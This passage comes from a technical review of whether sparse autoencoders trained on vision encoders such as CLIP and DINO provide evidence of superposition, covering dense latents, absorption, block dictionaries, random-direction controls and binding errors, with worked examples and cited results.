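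The number of active latents also depends on the token and the layer. In the CLIP SAEs trained on all tokens, the class token had 40 active latents after the first layer, 10 after the third and 1,189 after the last. This token starts as the same learned vector for every image, so it carries little information about the image until attention brings some in from the patches. The average over all tokens peaked after the fifth layer and then fell to about 1,400.

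The dictionaries trained on one kind of token show a similar shift. The share of class-token latents that ever became active rose from 4% in the first layer to nearly 100% in the last, while the share for patches fell unevenly from 100% to 56%. Joseph and colleagues interpret this as information moving from the patches to the class token, and conclude that the best number of active latents probably differs by token and layer. The strength of the sparsity penalty also varied between layers, which may explain some of the trend.

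They suggest several reasons why vision SAEs are denser than language ones. Images may contain more at once than text does, and the class token has to summarise a whole image. The training methods come from work on language and may suit images badly. Patch size could also matter. CLIP ViT-B/32 turns an image into about 50 tokens, while GPT-2 reads up to 1,024, so each patch covers about 20 times as large a share of its input as a GPT-2 token does. Dividing 500 active latents by 20 gives 25, which is within the range for language.

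This last correction may explain why a patch has so much to represent, but it doesn't reduce the interference among the features active in one vector.

### Whether the density belongs to the model

An SAE may use 500 latents because 500 features are active, or because its training did not push it to use fewer. Joseph and colleagues trained two kinds of SAE on CLIP's class token at the same layers, which allows a comparison. One kind used a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, and the other used the top-k rule with exactly 64 active latents.

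| Layer of CLIP | Active latents, ReLU SAE | Variance explained, ReLU SAE | Variance explained, top-k SAE with 64 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd | 712 | 96% | 96% |
| 6th | 507 | 94% | 93% |
| 9th | 623 | 76% | 87% |
| 12th | 386 | 65% | 84% |

In all twelve layers, the top-k SAE explained at least as much variance as the ReLU SAE or came within one percentage point of it, with 5 to 15 times fewer active latents. Most of the ReLU SAEs' density on this token therefore comes from the SAEs, not from CLIP.

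The evidence for patches is less clear. In the eleventh layer, an SAE with a much stronger penalty used only 89 latents per patch but explained 72% of the variance. In the layers on either side, SAEs with weak penalties used about 840 latents and explained 99%. The patches may really be denser than the class token, or a better training method might close the gap.

Sixty-four active latents may be too few for the class token. Joseph and colleagues report that some latents in their top-k SAEs, which had 64 or 128 active latents, still responded to unrelated things, and they suspect that more active latents are needed.

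Suppose the density were a property of the model, and CLIP had 49,152 features with random directions in 768 dimensions. If 500 of them were active at strength 1, the interference in each reading would have a standard deviation of √(500/768), or about 0.81. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would falsely detect 27% of the absent features, or about 13,000. With 64 active features, the standard deviation would be 0.29, and there would be about 2,000 false detections.

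Sparse optimisation would not make the features recoverable in the denser case. To recover k active features out of F, it needs a width of order k log(F/k). Before any constant factor, that is about 2,300 dimensions for 500 active features and about 425 for 64. A layer of 768 dimensions could not store 500 active features recoverably, so it would fail the second condition of the definition of superposition. Extreme density would therefore be evidence against superposition in these layers, although it might seem to imply more interference.

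CLIP is reliable on individual concepts, so it can't be in this state. Many of the 500 active latents may describe the same few features, be only weakly active, or have directions that are far from random. Superposition can explain errors on combinations only if the density of active features is moderate, low enough for the model to read one object correctly but high enough for a second object to cause mistakes. Counts of active latents in current SAEs are too uncertain to show whether CLIP is in that range.

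### Reconstructions that lower the loss

A common way to test an SAE is to replace the vision encoder's activations h with the reconstruction ĥ as the encoder runs, and measure how much worse the model performs. The loss usually rises because the reconstruction omits some of the information in h. In a second surprising result, *Prisma* found that this replacement sometimes lowered the loss.

For DINO, the loss fell in five of the twelve layers, with the largest drop in the eighth, from 1.885 to 1.869. It rose in the other seven, by up to 0.12. For CLIP, the clearest decrease was for the class token with top-k SAEs. The loss fell in each of the last five layers, and the drop grew with depth. In the final layer, the loss went from 6.762 to 6.758.

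Joseph and colleagues suggest that the SAE removes noise, but say that the mechanism is unclear. This noise may not be interference. An SAE could reduce interference only by leaving out active features or changing their strengths or directions, because otherwise a later layer would read the reconstruction with the same interference. The SAE could also lower the loss by removing variation unrelated to the task or by changing the length of the vector.

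The size of the effect in CLIP is also hard to judge. Guessing evenly among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the labelled photo collection used here, gives a loss of ln 1,000, or 6.908, which is almost exactly what Joseph and colleagues measured when they set the activations to zero. The intact model's loss is only slightly lower, at 6.762, even though CLIP classifies most ImageNet photos correctly. This is probably because they calculated the loss from raw cosines, without the large factor by which CLIP normally multiplies them. On this scale, a drop of 0.004 does not necessarily mean more correct answers, and they do not report accuracy with and without the reconstruction.

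A useful control would replace the activations with another approximation that has the same error, such as one built from their principal components. If the loss fell just as much, the effect would have little to do with sparse features. The existing result shows that the reconstruction keeps most of what the model uses, but it is not evidence that features overlap or outnumber the dimensions.

### Other dictionaries for vision encoders

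Several groups have changed the design of the SAE to get more useful latents from vision models. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes a Matryoshka SAE, which learns to describe an activation at several levels of detail. This may give people a convenient order for reading the latents, but Shi and colleagues point out that Matryoshka training in general builds in the hierarchy through its nesting. Finding broad and narrow latents in such a dictionary does not show that the model organises its features in the same way.

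Archetypal SAEs build each dictionary direction from averages of real activations to make repeated training runs produce similar dictionaries. According to a review by Shi and colleagues, a 2026 study by Brzozowski and Chung traces the reported stability to a shared starting point. Universal SAEs are designed to find latents that several vision models share. A shared latent would be less likely to be an accident of one network, but models can share a feature whether or not its direction overlaps with those of other features.

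SAE latents can also be compared with brain recordings. In *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on every layer of six vision encoders, including versions of CLIP and DINO, with dictionaries 16 times as wide as the layer. They compared the latents with brain scans of eight people who had looked at the same photographs. For each small volume of visual cortex, they picked the latent whose activity matched best. The best match had a cosine similarity of 0.76, and the average across volumes was 0.24. Latents matched to a face-selective region responded to faces, and those matched to a food-selective region responded to food.

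With thousands of latents in each layer, some good matches would turn up by chance, so the maximum is weaker evidence than the average. The study supports the view that some latents correspond to meaningful visual categories, but it does not test how their directions are arranged.

Finding that latents are cleaner than neurons would not establish superposition either, because the same result would appear if the features were perpendicular to each other but not aligned with individual neurons.

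### Features with more than one dimension

An ordinary SAE gives each concept a single direction. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that many visual concepts need more than one direction because they vary continuously. A curve, for example, varies in orientation as well as in how strongly it is present.

Their method gives each concept a block of b directions, which together span a small subspace. The activation vector becomes a sum over the active blocks:

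h ≈ Σ_g D_g z_g

Here D_g is a matrix whose columns are the directions of block g, and z_g is a vector of b numbers. The norm of z_g measures how strongly the concept is present, and its direction within the block indicates which version is present. The main variant keeps the k blocks whose z_g has the largest norm and sets the rest to zero. With b = 1, this is nearly an ordinary top-k SAE, except that values can be negative.

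Fel and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data with 128 known concepts, four active at a time, in 128 dimensions. Half the concepts were single directions, and half were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and spirals, which need two or three dimensions each. The concepts would have needed about 240 dimensions to fit without overlap. On average across concepts, a single block recovered 93% to 97% of the variance in a concept's contribution, compared with 53% for an ordinary top-k SAE. The test shows that concepts in superposition can be recovered, but the researchers built this superposition into the data.

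They then returned to the curve detectors of InceptionV1 and trained a version with 16 dimensions per block. One block responded to curves of every orientation. As a synthetic curve turned through 360 degrees, the block's contribution traced a closed loop. They split this loop into parts that go round once, twice, three times and so on per turn of the curve. The first three parts carried 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. To test whether the method itself produced the higher parts, they fed the block a signal that contained only the once-round part plus random noise. Each higher part then carried only about 0.04% of the variance, so the method had not produced them.

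The part that goes round twice during one full rotation of a curve has the same value for two curves 180 degrees apart. Fel and colleagues use this to explain why some curve neurons respond to both. It might also explain the neuron that Gorton's SAE split into two curve latents and a combined one, if that neuron's two preferred orientations are roughly opposite. The neuron would then be responding to one part of a single concept rather than to a mixture of two unrelated features.

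Fel and colleagues trained 288 dictionaries on the 768-dimensional patch activations from the last layer of DINOv3, a newer relative of DINO. The dictionaries had between 4,096 and 32,768 blocks, with up to 32 dimensions per block and 8 to 64 blocks active. Larger blocks always reconstruct better, so reconstruction error could not show which size was best. They instead calculated how many bits it would take to transmit an activation vector to a fixed accuracy, including the bits needed to identify the active blocks. This measure favours blocks when several directions tend to be active together. For example, identifying 16 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 148 bits. If each block has three directions, identifying the same 48 directions individually out of 12,288 takes about 449 bits.

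In the main variant, descriptions were shortest with two to four dimensions per block. In a variant with fewer constraints, the best size was between one and three, so single directions were sometimes best. Fel and colleagues caution that the differences near the optimum were small, and that the general advantage of blocks is a more reliable finding than any particular best size.

They also measured how many of its dimensions a block uses, and concluded that DINOv3's concepts have about three on average. This figure comes from the stable rank, which gives most weight to the strongest directions. The effective rank, which gives more weight to weak directions, was about ten in two of the three variants when blocks had 16 dimensions available.

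Some of the DINOv3 blocks are easy to interpret. The researchers rendered twelve objects under a moving artificial sun and looked for blocks that varied with the light. One block followed the amount of sunlight and another followed the amount of shadow, regardless of the object. The researchers chose these two from thousands by how well they followed the light in these renders, so the selection may explain some of the close match. Blocks also detected ImageNet classes better than single latents did, but the researchers used the class labels to fit the best direction within each block, which isn't possible with a single latent.

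The DINOv3 results show interpretable blocks and a more compact description of the activations. They do not show that the model has more recoverable concepts than dimensions, because the researchers chose the number of blocks.

### What blocks do to the count of features

If Fel and colleagues are right, the number of latents in an ordinary SAE can be a poor guide to the number of features. Suppose an SAE covers the curve concept with twelve latents, one for every 30 degrees. The first three parts of the loop each take up two dimensions, so the twelve directions lie almost entirely in a six-dimensional space. If each part is a perfect circle and the three circles are mutually perpendicular, neighbouring latents have a cosine similarity of about 0.68.

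Counting latents would give twelve features in six dimensions, with large overlaps. A decoder could recover all twelve values, since each depends only on the orientation and strength of the curve. The set would therefore meet both conditions for superposition, although the network might be representing one concept with a single continuous variable. The definition can't be used to decide whether the latents are one feature or twelve, because it applies only once the list of features has been chosen.

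A dictionary with more latents may also reconstruct activations better because it divides the same concepts more finely, so better reconstruction does not necessarily show that a model has a great many features. Fel and colleagues found that wider dictionaries reconstructed DINOv3's activations better, but also that the advantage of blocks over single directions shrank as the dictionaries widened. Their explanation is that a wide dictionary can cover one concept with several smaller units.

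Blocks can also make superposition more likely, because each concept takes up more dimensions. A layer with 768 dimensions fits only 256 perpendicular blocks of three dimensions. A model with 500 such concepts would have to let some of them overlap, even though 500 single directions would have fitted.

Interference can also arise inside a block. Suppose a block represented orientation only by the part of the loop that goes round once. Two equally strong curves at 0 and 90 degrees in the same place would add up to the same vector as one stronger curve at 45 degrees. The part that goes round twice can prevent this confusion, because it cancels out for the two curves but not for the single one. The parts that go round more than once may therefore help the network represent several curves at once, although Fel and colleagues tested only one curve at a time.

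Alternatively, the curved shape may arise from the single directions. Shi and colleagues discuss a similar dispute about language models, some of which represent the months of the year on a circle. Prieto and colleagues produced such a circle by compressing twelve separate but correlated features into fewer dimensions. A loop in activation space could therefore be one curved feature or many overlapping ones. To tell which, researchers would need to know whether the network can vary the supposedly separate features independently.

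Ordinary classification comes closer than any of these dictionaries to measuring how many features can be recovered. CLIP sorts images into 1,000 ImageNet classes using a class token with 768 dimensions, so the class directions cannot all be perpendicular. To the extent that CLIP is accurate, it recovers more properties than the token has dimensions. But each ImageNet photo has one label, so classification tests only one labelled feature at a time, while the errors that superposition is supposed to explain occur when several features are present.

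### Interventions on latents

Changing a latent and observing the result can show whether the model uses the latent's direction, which even a good description of the latent can't show. Much of this work involves image generators, where the effect is visible. Fel and colleagues trained their method on SDXL, a text-to-image model, and found blocks for concepts such as pretzels, hats and coffee. They prompted SDXL for a picture of a pretzel and held the pretzel block at a different value each time. Neighbouring values gave similar pretzels, while distant values gave different kinds. They show this with selected pictures and don't measure how often it works or what else changes.

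Steering can work even with a dictionary that is hardly sparse. Joseph and colleagues examined an existing SAE for the vision encoder of Kandinsky, another image generator. Other researchers had successfully steered the generated images with this SAE, even though it had 122,631 active latents on the class token. Successful steering is therefore poor evidence that the dictionary has separated the model's features.

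Strong interventions can also damage the generated images. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Cassano and co-workers tested published methods that erase a concept from image generators by giving its latents negative values. At a typical strength, between 45% and 100% of the changed activations had lengths outside the normal range, depending on the SAE. Between 43% and 61% of the images had visible faults, compared with 1% or 2% for the unmodified generators. The latents were good for locating the concept but poor for removing it. When the researchers used one method's latents only to find the affected patches, and then replaced those patches, the share of faulty images fell from 57% to 16%.

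Shi and colleagues note that a successful intervention on a latent supports a causal claim about it but does not establish that features outnumber dimensions. It also does not show whether the latent's direction interferes with the readout of other latents. A researcher could test for this interference in a vision encoder by adding one latent's direction to the activations and measuring the model's score for a different property that is absent from the image. If there is interference, the score should change in proportion to the overlap between the latent's direction and the property's direction. Adding a direction of the same length without that overlap should not change the score.

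## What a sparse autoencoder can and cannot establish about superposition

Finding many clean latents in a wide SAE does not by itself show that the model stores many overlapping features. That inference requires four assumptions, each of which can fail even when the SAE has a low reconstruction error. First, the latents must be clean because of something the model learned, and not because almost any direction looks meaningful to someone who studies its strongest examples. Second, each latent must stand for one feature of the model, so that the number of latents gives the number of features. Third, dictionary directions must overlap only where feature directions do. Fourth, a latent must be active whenever its feature is present, because superposition requires features to be recoverable.

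### Structure that comes from the sparsity rule

Suppose a layer with eight dimensions represents four colours and four shapes, each at strength 1 along its own perpendicular direction. Every training image contains one object, so the layer represents a red square as the sum of the "red" and "square" directions. An SAE can reconstruct this vector with two latents, one for "red" and one for "square", whose values add up to 2. It can also use a single latent for "red square", with a direction midway between the two and a value of 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, but the single latent has a lower sparsity penalty, whether the penalty counts active latents or sums their values.

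A dictionary with one latent for each of the sixteen combinations therefore beats a dictionary of the eight true directions. It has twice as many latents as the layer has dimensions. Each latent is easy to describe, and any two that share a colour or a shape have a cosine of 0.5. A researcher who saw only this dictionary would probably conclude that the layer was in superposition, even though the layer's eight features do not overlap.

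These latents can also give a wrong description when one vector represents two objects. For a red square beside a green circle, the vector is the sum of "red", "square", "green" and "circle". The latents "red square" and "green circle" reconstruct it exactly, but "red circle" and "green square" do so just as sparsely. The SAE's active latents could therefore indicate a green square that isn't in the picture, even though the layer represents all four properties without interference.

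Some latents in real dictionaries may be combinations of this kind. In an experiment described by Shi and colleagues, Leask and co-workers trained a second SAE, with 2,304 latents, on the 49,152 dictionary directions of an SAE for GPT-2. The second SAE used about four latents per direction and explained 55% of the variance in the directions. Leask and co-workers interpret the original latents as compositions of simpler concepts, but they did not test whether GPT-2 itself uses the simpler concepts or the compositions.

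Another distortion, called absorption, arises when one feature is active only if a more general one is, as "poodle" implies "dog". A faithful SAE would activate both latents on a picture of a poodle. An SAE can use one fewer latent by adding the "dog" direction to the dictionary direction for "poodle" and changing the encoder so that the "dog" latent stays inactive on poodles. The reconstruction stays exact, but the "dog" latent no longer activates on all dogs.

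Shi and colleagues calculate this for two perpendicular feature directions, "dog" and "poodle". If the SAE moves a share δ of the "dog" direction into the "poodle" latent, the latent values on a poodle add up to 2 − δ, so the sparsity penalty is lowest when it moves the whole direction and the sum is 1. This assumes that the latent's dictionary direction can grow longer. If dictionary directions have length 1, as is usual, the sum falls only to 1.41, which is still below 2. The two dictionary directions then have a cosine of 0.71, although the feature directions are perpendicular.

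Training does lead to this solution in simple cases. *A is for Absorption* (2024) trained SAEs on synthetic data with four known features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When one feature could be active only if another was, absorption appeared in the latents for those two.

The same happens in a trained language model, Gemma 2. Shi and colleagues describe a latent that detected words beginning with S but did not activate on "short", where a latent specific to that word activated instead. Removing the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, and no other latent had a comparable effect. Across many dictionaries, the average absorption rate reached about 35%, though this figure depends on hand-set thresholds and covers only first-letter spelling.

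*HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" for a related case, in which one latent for a family, such as "fruit", replaces the latents for its members, such as "apple" and "banana". If k members are active together and α is the size of what distinguishes each from the family, the replacement becomes cheaper once the sparsity penalty λ exceeds

λ_c = α²k / (k − 1)

Leaving out the distinguishing parts adds α²k to the squared error, while using one latent instead of k avoids k − 1 penalties. With α = 0.5, the penalty above which a single latent gives the lower loss is 0.5 for two active members and 0.31 for five. An SAE trained on full fruit bowls would therefore merge the individual fruits into one latent at a weaker penalty than an SAE trained on pairs of fruits.

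A dictionary that is too narrow has a different problem, called hedging. *Feature Hedging* (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on two features. The latent mixed in some of the second feature's direction when that feature was active only with the first, and a negative amount when the two features tended to exclude each other. The SAE itself produces this negative component, although it resembles the negative overlap that toy models develop between features that never occur together.

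These distortions matter most in studies of combinations. If a "red square" latent absorbs "red", the "red" latent will activate on red circles but not on red squares. A researcher could mistake this for interference between "red" and "square", although the network itself may still represent "red" correctly. Counts of co-active latents would also miss the pair, because one conjunction latent has replaced both. The overlaps in the dictionary would be a poor guide to which combinations should produce errors.

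Counting a sparse autoencoder's latents also can't show how many features a network has, because the training loss can be lower with many more latents than the data has clusters. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and co-workers on data drawn from two round clusters in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower sum of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary with two latents, for every penalty weight up to about 7.

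### Random directions and repeated training

People can find meaning in random directions. In a 2021 study that Shi and colleagues review, Bolukbasi and co-workers showed annotators the sentences that most strongly activated a direction in the language model BERT. The annotators found a pattern in 80% of these sets of sentences for individual coordinates and 82% for random directions, but in only 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. Sentences close together in activation space tend to have something in common, whichever direction a researcher uses to select them.

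*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tests whether standard scores for SAEs depend on the directions that training finds. It compares ordinary SAEs trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 with three restricted versions. The first had its dictionary directions fixed at random values, and the second had its encoder weights fixed the same way. The third could adjust its dictionary directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Training could still change everything else. The restricted versions came close to the ordinary SAEs on four common tests.

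| Test | Ordinary SAEs | Restricted SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well a written description predicts a latent's activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a named concept from few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one attribute without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The limit of 0.8 still lets a direction move far enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular to its starting point, so some of these latents may have learned a good deal. The results also vary between tests. Shi and colleagues note that the gap widened when the concept detector could use five latents instead of one. In a separate experiment that required precise control of one task in GPT-2, an SAE with fixed random directions did much worse than trained ones.

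SAEs can also find information that a model acquired through training. Shi and colleagues report another experiment, in which Karvonen and co-workers trained SAEs on a transformer that had learned chess from lists of moves, and on an untrained copy. The best SAE for the trained model let them reconstruct the board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for the untrained copy. The control by Korznikov and colleagues therefore weakens the evidence from particular scores, but does not show that SAEs are useless. The same control would help in studies of CLIP and DINO, where researchers often judge latents by the images that activate them most strongly.

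A latent that appears in only one training run is unlikely to be a basic unit of the model. When Leask and co-workers trained two SAEs of the same size from different random seeds, 94% of the directions in one had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some direction in the other. Shi and colleagues also review a 2026 study in which Gerasimov and co-workers found that stable latents carried most of the useful signal. The unstable ones lay mostly in smaller subspaces that did recur between runs, as though each SAE represented the same information along different axes.

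Agreement between seeds rules out some accidents of training, but every run uses the same sparsity rule. If that rule favours absorption, every run may find the same absorbed latent. In the "dog" and "poodle" example, the absorbed direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the true "poodle" direction, so it would pass a threshold of 0.7 even when compared with the true direction.

### Latents that match a feature but stay silent

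A dictionary direction can also match a feature's direction perfectly while the encoder never activates the corresponding latent. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested for this in a toy network that compressed 32 features into eight dimensions and represented 22 of them well. Bal counted a feature as recovered if some dictionary direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it. The matching latent was never active for 2 of the 22 features in a well-trained SAE, and for 17 in a poorly trained one.

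Some of these failures came from features stored at opposite ends of one axis. Because the test ignored sign, a latent for one feature also counted as a match for the other, but its ReLU let it respond to only one. Other failures occurred because competing latents took all the places allowed by the top-k rule. Bal found five opposite pairs in which a latent was useless for detecting one of the features but could still steer the network's output for it.

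Bal then tested a GPT-2 SAE on 83 concepts. Only seven passed the cosine threshold, and one of the seven matching latents did not activate. Seven latents are too few to estimate how often this happens in trained models, but the toy result shows that a latent can match a concept's direction without detecting the concept.

### Why probes and SAEs fail on new combinations

Linear probes and SAEs often fail on new combinations of familiar features, which limits their use in studying such combinations. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) examines why. It distinguishes the space of feature strengths, which has one axis per feature, from the activation space, which has fewer dimensions. In the space of feature strengths, a flat boundary always separates inputs where "red" is stronger than 0.5 from the rest. After compression into the activation space, there may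 be no flat boundary that separates them correctly.

A small example has three features in two dimensions, each either 0 or 1, with no more than two active at once. "Red" has the direction (1, 0), "square" (0.6, 0.8) and "striped" (−0.8, 0.6). The seven possible inputs produce seven different vectors, so a suitable decoder can tell them all apart. Four of these inputs contain no red, and their vectors form the corners of a rectangle:

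- nothing, at (0, 0)
- square, at (0.6, 0.8)
- striped, at (−0.8, 0.6)
- striped square, at (−0.2, 1.4)

A red, striped input gives (0.2, 0.6), which lies inside the rectangle. Any linear detector that rejects all four corners also rejects every point between them, so no linear detector for "red" can classify all seven inputs correctly.

Suppose that training never includes an input that is both red and striped. A linear probe can still be perfect on the other six. For example, it can report red whenever the first coordinate minus half the second exceeds 0.6. On the unseen combination that difference is −0.1, so the probe misses the red, and the researcher could not have predicted this from its training accuracy.

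Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this at a larger scale on synthetic data with 50 to 10,000 features and random directions. One target feature appeared only with partners from one half of the feature list during training, and only with partners from the other half during testing. The task was to decide whether the target's strength exceeded 0.5, using either the activations or the values inferred by each method.

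They compared the SAE encoder, which infers feature strengths in a single learned step, with per-sample sparse inference, a version of sparse optimisation that tolerates some reconstruction error. It starts afresh for each vector h and searches for the values z that minimise

½‖h − Dz‖² + λ Σᵢ|zᵢ|

where D is the dictionary. This search has no memory of which features used to occur together. With the true dictionary, it reached an accuracy of about 97% on the new combinations for every number of features tested. The compressed vectors therefore still held the information.

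With 100 features, ten active at a time, and 47 dimensions, all SAE types did worse than a linear probe on new combinations of features, even with up to 100,000 training examples. The probe was right 68% of the time. An older method, which alternates between per-sample inference and improving the dictionary, reached 88% with 1,000 examples.

The researchers then tried to repair the SAEs by keeping their dictionaries and replacing their encoders with per-sample inference. They measured recovery by pairing latents with true features and averaging the correlations, so a perfect score is 1. With the SAE dictionaries, the score stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4 whichever encoder they used. The older method, which learned its own dictionary, scored between 0.75 and 0.95. In an appendix, they report that replacing the encoders closed part of the gap, mostly on new combinations, but a large gap remained.

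Better inference can't recover a direction that the dictionary lacks, because inference can only describe a vector using the directions in the dictionary. If the dictionary contains "red square" where it should contain "red", inference will find the best description that uses "red square".

This finding had two limits. With 100 features, top-k SAEs learned fairly accurate directions, with an average cosine of 0.93 to the true ones, and performed nearly as well as the older method. With 5,000 features, a top-k SAE activated the right number of latents, about ten, but only 3% of them were correct. No method, including the older one, learned a good dictionary at this size, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning the dictionary is the main unsolved problem.

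The experiments used language models rather than a vision encoder, and they did not withhold any combinations. But the result changes how one should interpret failures in vision. If a CLIP latent for "striped" does not activate on the first striped red object, the latent may be at fault even though CLIP encodes both properties correctly. A researcher therefore needs to compare the latent's errors with the model's errors on the same images.

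### When an SAE can recover features

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the best solution an SAE can reach when the true features are in superposition. They assumed that the features are independent, that their directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, and that the SAE uses the same weights for its encoder and decoder. Under these assumptions, one optimal SAE has exactly the true feature directions. But it recovers the feature strengths accurately only if the features are so sparse that almost every input contains at most one.

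In one example, the first feature has an axis to itself and the other two lie at opposite ends of a second axis. Their true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, but the SAE assigns them 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the second feature, which is the strongest, appears weaker than the first. In another example, three active features lie 120 degrees apart, and the SAE assigns zero to two of them.

Cui and colleagues attribute these errors to the SAE, but some of the information is lost in the layer itself. In the second example, feature strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same activation vector as 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, so no decoder could recover the originals with certainty. The examples therefore combine the SAE's limits with the layer's failure to keep its features apart, and someone looking only at the latents could not distinguish the two.

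As a remedy, Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight in the training loss to dimensions that mix more features. They tested this on synthetic data and on pretrained language and vision models, and report that it made latents easier to interpret. In the pretrained models, they estimated how mixed each dimension was from its variance or from the semantic consistency of the inputs that activate it. The vision experiments therefore support the method as a way to get cleaner latents, but they can't test whether it recovers the encoder's true features, because those features are unknown.

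Matching the SAE's sparsity to the data does not guarantee success either. Korznikov and colleagues built synthetic vectors from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct average sparsity. When all features were equally common, a top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them. An SAE that applied the same limit only as an average over a batch recovered three of the 3,200, although it explained 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, the top-k SAE recovered 43% and three other types recovered 7% to 9%, mainly the most common features. Rare features are therefore especially likely to be missing from a dictionary, which is a problem for studies of rare combinations.

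Choosing an SAE by its reconstruction error can even select the wrong dictionary. In Bal's toy network, a top-k SAE with four active latents recovered all 22 well-represented features. With 13 active latents, the reconstruction error was 34 times smaller, but the SAE recovered only 11% of the features. The dense CLIP dictionaries in *Prisma* could have the same problem on a larger scale.

### What the failures say about superposition

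A defender of superposition can reply that all these failures come from the sparse autoencoder. Superposition is a claim about how a network arranges its features, and a bad dictionary does not change that arrangement. Shi and colleagues make this point using absorption, which needs only a hierarchy of features and a sparsity penalty. Random-direction controls show that a score is uninformative, but not that the network's features are perpendicular. The synthetic tests by Korznikov and Barin-Pacela had superposition built in, and many SAEs still failed.

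This reply is correct, but it also weakens the positive evidence. If SAEs can fail on data with superposition and produce overlapping latents from data without it, their output is weak evidence for or against superposition in a vision encoder. Defenders can't dismiss the failures as artefacts and still count every clean, overlapping dictionary as confirmation.

Better evidence requires checking the dictionary against something that the sparsity rule did not create. Researchers can use labelled images to find directions for named properties and check how many of those properties one decoder recovers from the same activations. They can also train an SAE on synthetic data with perpendicular features to measure how much overlap the SAE produces by itself.

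### From decodable features to predicted interventions

Shi and colleagues distinguish six kinds of claim about a feature, and a result that supports one does not necessarily support the others. The table restates them, using a test for "red" in CLIP as an example.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Example for "red" in CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is decodable | A decoder does better than a guess that ignores the activations | A classifier detects red objects better than chance |
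| Its value is accessible | A stated type of decoder recovers the strength to a stated accuracy | Estimates of redness remain accurate on new images with several objects |
| Its direction is identified | The method finds the network's own direction, under conditions that rule out alternatives | Different seeds and labelled images give the same direction, and the "red" latent responds to red squares as well as red circles |
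| The reconstruction can replace the activations | The model behaves the same after the replacement | CLIP ranks captions as before, and does worse with a non-sparse approximation that has the same error |
| The model uses the feature | Changing the feature changes the output through the proposed pathway | Increasing "red" raises the scores of captions that mention red, and a control edit of the same size does not |
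| The account predicts new interventions | It predicts the results of experiments that did not help to build it | The measured overlaps predict which other captions will gain or lose score after an edit to "red" |

Establishing one of these claims does not necessarily establish another. A latent can steer a model without detecting its feature, as in Bal's opposite pairs, and a probe can decode a property that the model never uses.

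## Interference and missing binding as explanations of CLIP's confusions

Interference and missing binding could each make CLIP confuse a red square beside a green circle with a green square beside a red circle. Only interference involves superposition, but both can produce similar average scores on swapped captions.

### Two pictures with one code

Suppose a layer has perpendicular directions for "red", "green", "square" and "circle", and represents a picture by adding up the properties of its objects. A red square beside a green circle then gives

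(red + square) + (green + circle) = (1, 1, 1, 1)

and a green square beside a red circle gives

(green + square) + (red + circle) = (1, 1, 1, 1)

No two directions overlap, so there is no interference, and a detector for any one of the four properties is right on both pictures. But the pictures have the same vector, so no decoder can tell them apart. A wider layer would not help, because the sum contains no information about which properties go together. Binding can therefore fail completely in a layer without superposition.

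The ambiguity grows with the number of objects. If n objects all differ in colour and in shape, there are n! ways to pair the colours with the shapes (2 for two objects, 120 for five), and all of them give the same sum. Two pictures have the same sum only if they contain the same properties the same number of times, so two red squares can still be distinguished from one.

A model with this code would give the correct caption and the swapped caption equal scores, so it would be right half the time by chance. CLIP is close to that on two-object scenes, at 50% to 56%. It picks the right caption for single objects 92% of the time, so interference could produce the same result only if it had little effect on single objects but removed nearly all the difference between two pairings.

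### Conjunction features and position tags

A defender of superposition can reply that a trained network is unlikely to rely on a bare sum of features. It could instead give "red square" and "green circle" their own directions, and these conjunction features would record which colour belongs to which shape. *Auto-Comp* (Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki, 2026) tests colour binding with 250 kinds of object and 20 colours, which make 270 separate properties and 5,000 combinations. The output vector of CLIP ViT-L/14 has 768 dimensions, enough to give each property a perpendicular direction but too few to do so for every combination. Conjunction features would therefore have to overlap, and superposition might cause the confusions through interference between them.

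This argument needs particular conjunctions to overlap much more than random directions would, because the number of combinations is not enough by itself. If the 5,000 directions were random, two active conjunctions would add interference with a standard deviation of √(2/768), or 0.05, to the reading of an absent one. A false reading of 0.5 would be almost ten standard deviations from the average, so a picture of two objects would cause practically no confusion.

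Conjunctions that share a property may well have such overlaps. Suppose the direction of "red square" lies partly along the midpoint of "red" and "square" and partly along a private direction that belongs to red squares alone. Let β be the private direction's share of the squared length. If the private directions are perpendicular to everything else, two conjunctions with one property in common have an inner product of (1 − β)/2, and two with nothing in common have an inner product of 0. For a red square beside a green circle, the readings are

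"red square" (present): 1

"green square" (absent): (1 − β)/2 + (1 − β)/2 = 1 − β

Each object contributes half of the absent combination's reading, which is lower than a present combination's reading by β. With β = 1 there is no confusion, but with β = 0.1 the readings are 1 and 0.9, so a small disturbance could reverse their order. With β = 0 the readings are equal and the code is again the bare sum, so in this family of codes missing binding is the limit of heavy overlap between conjunction features.

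However, this overlap comes from the shared property and would exist even in a layer with spare dimensions. Errors that result from it would be evidence that overlap causes errors, but not that a shortage of dimensions causes the overlap.

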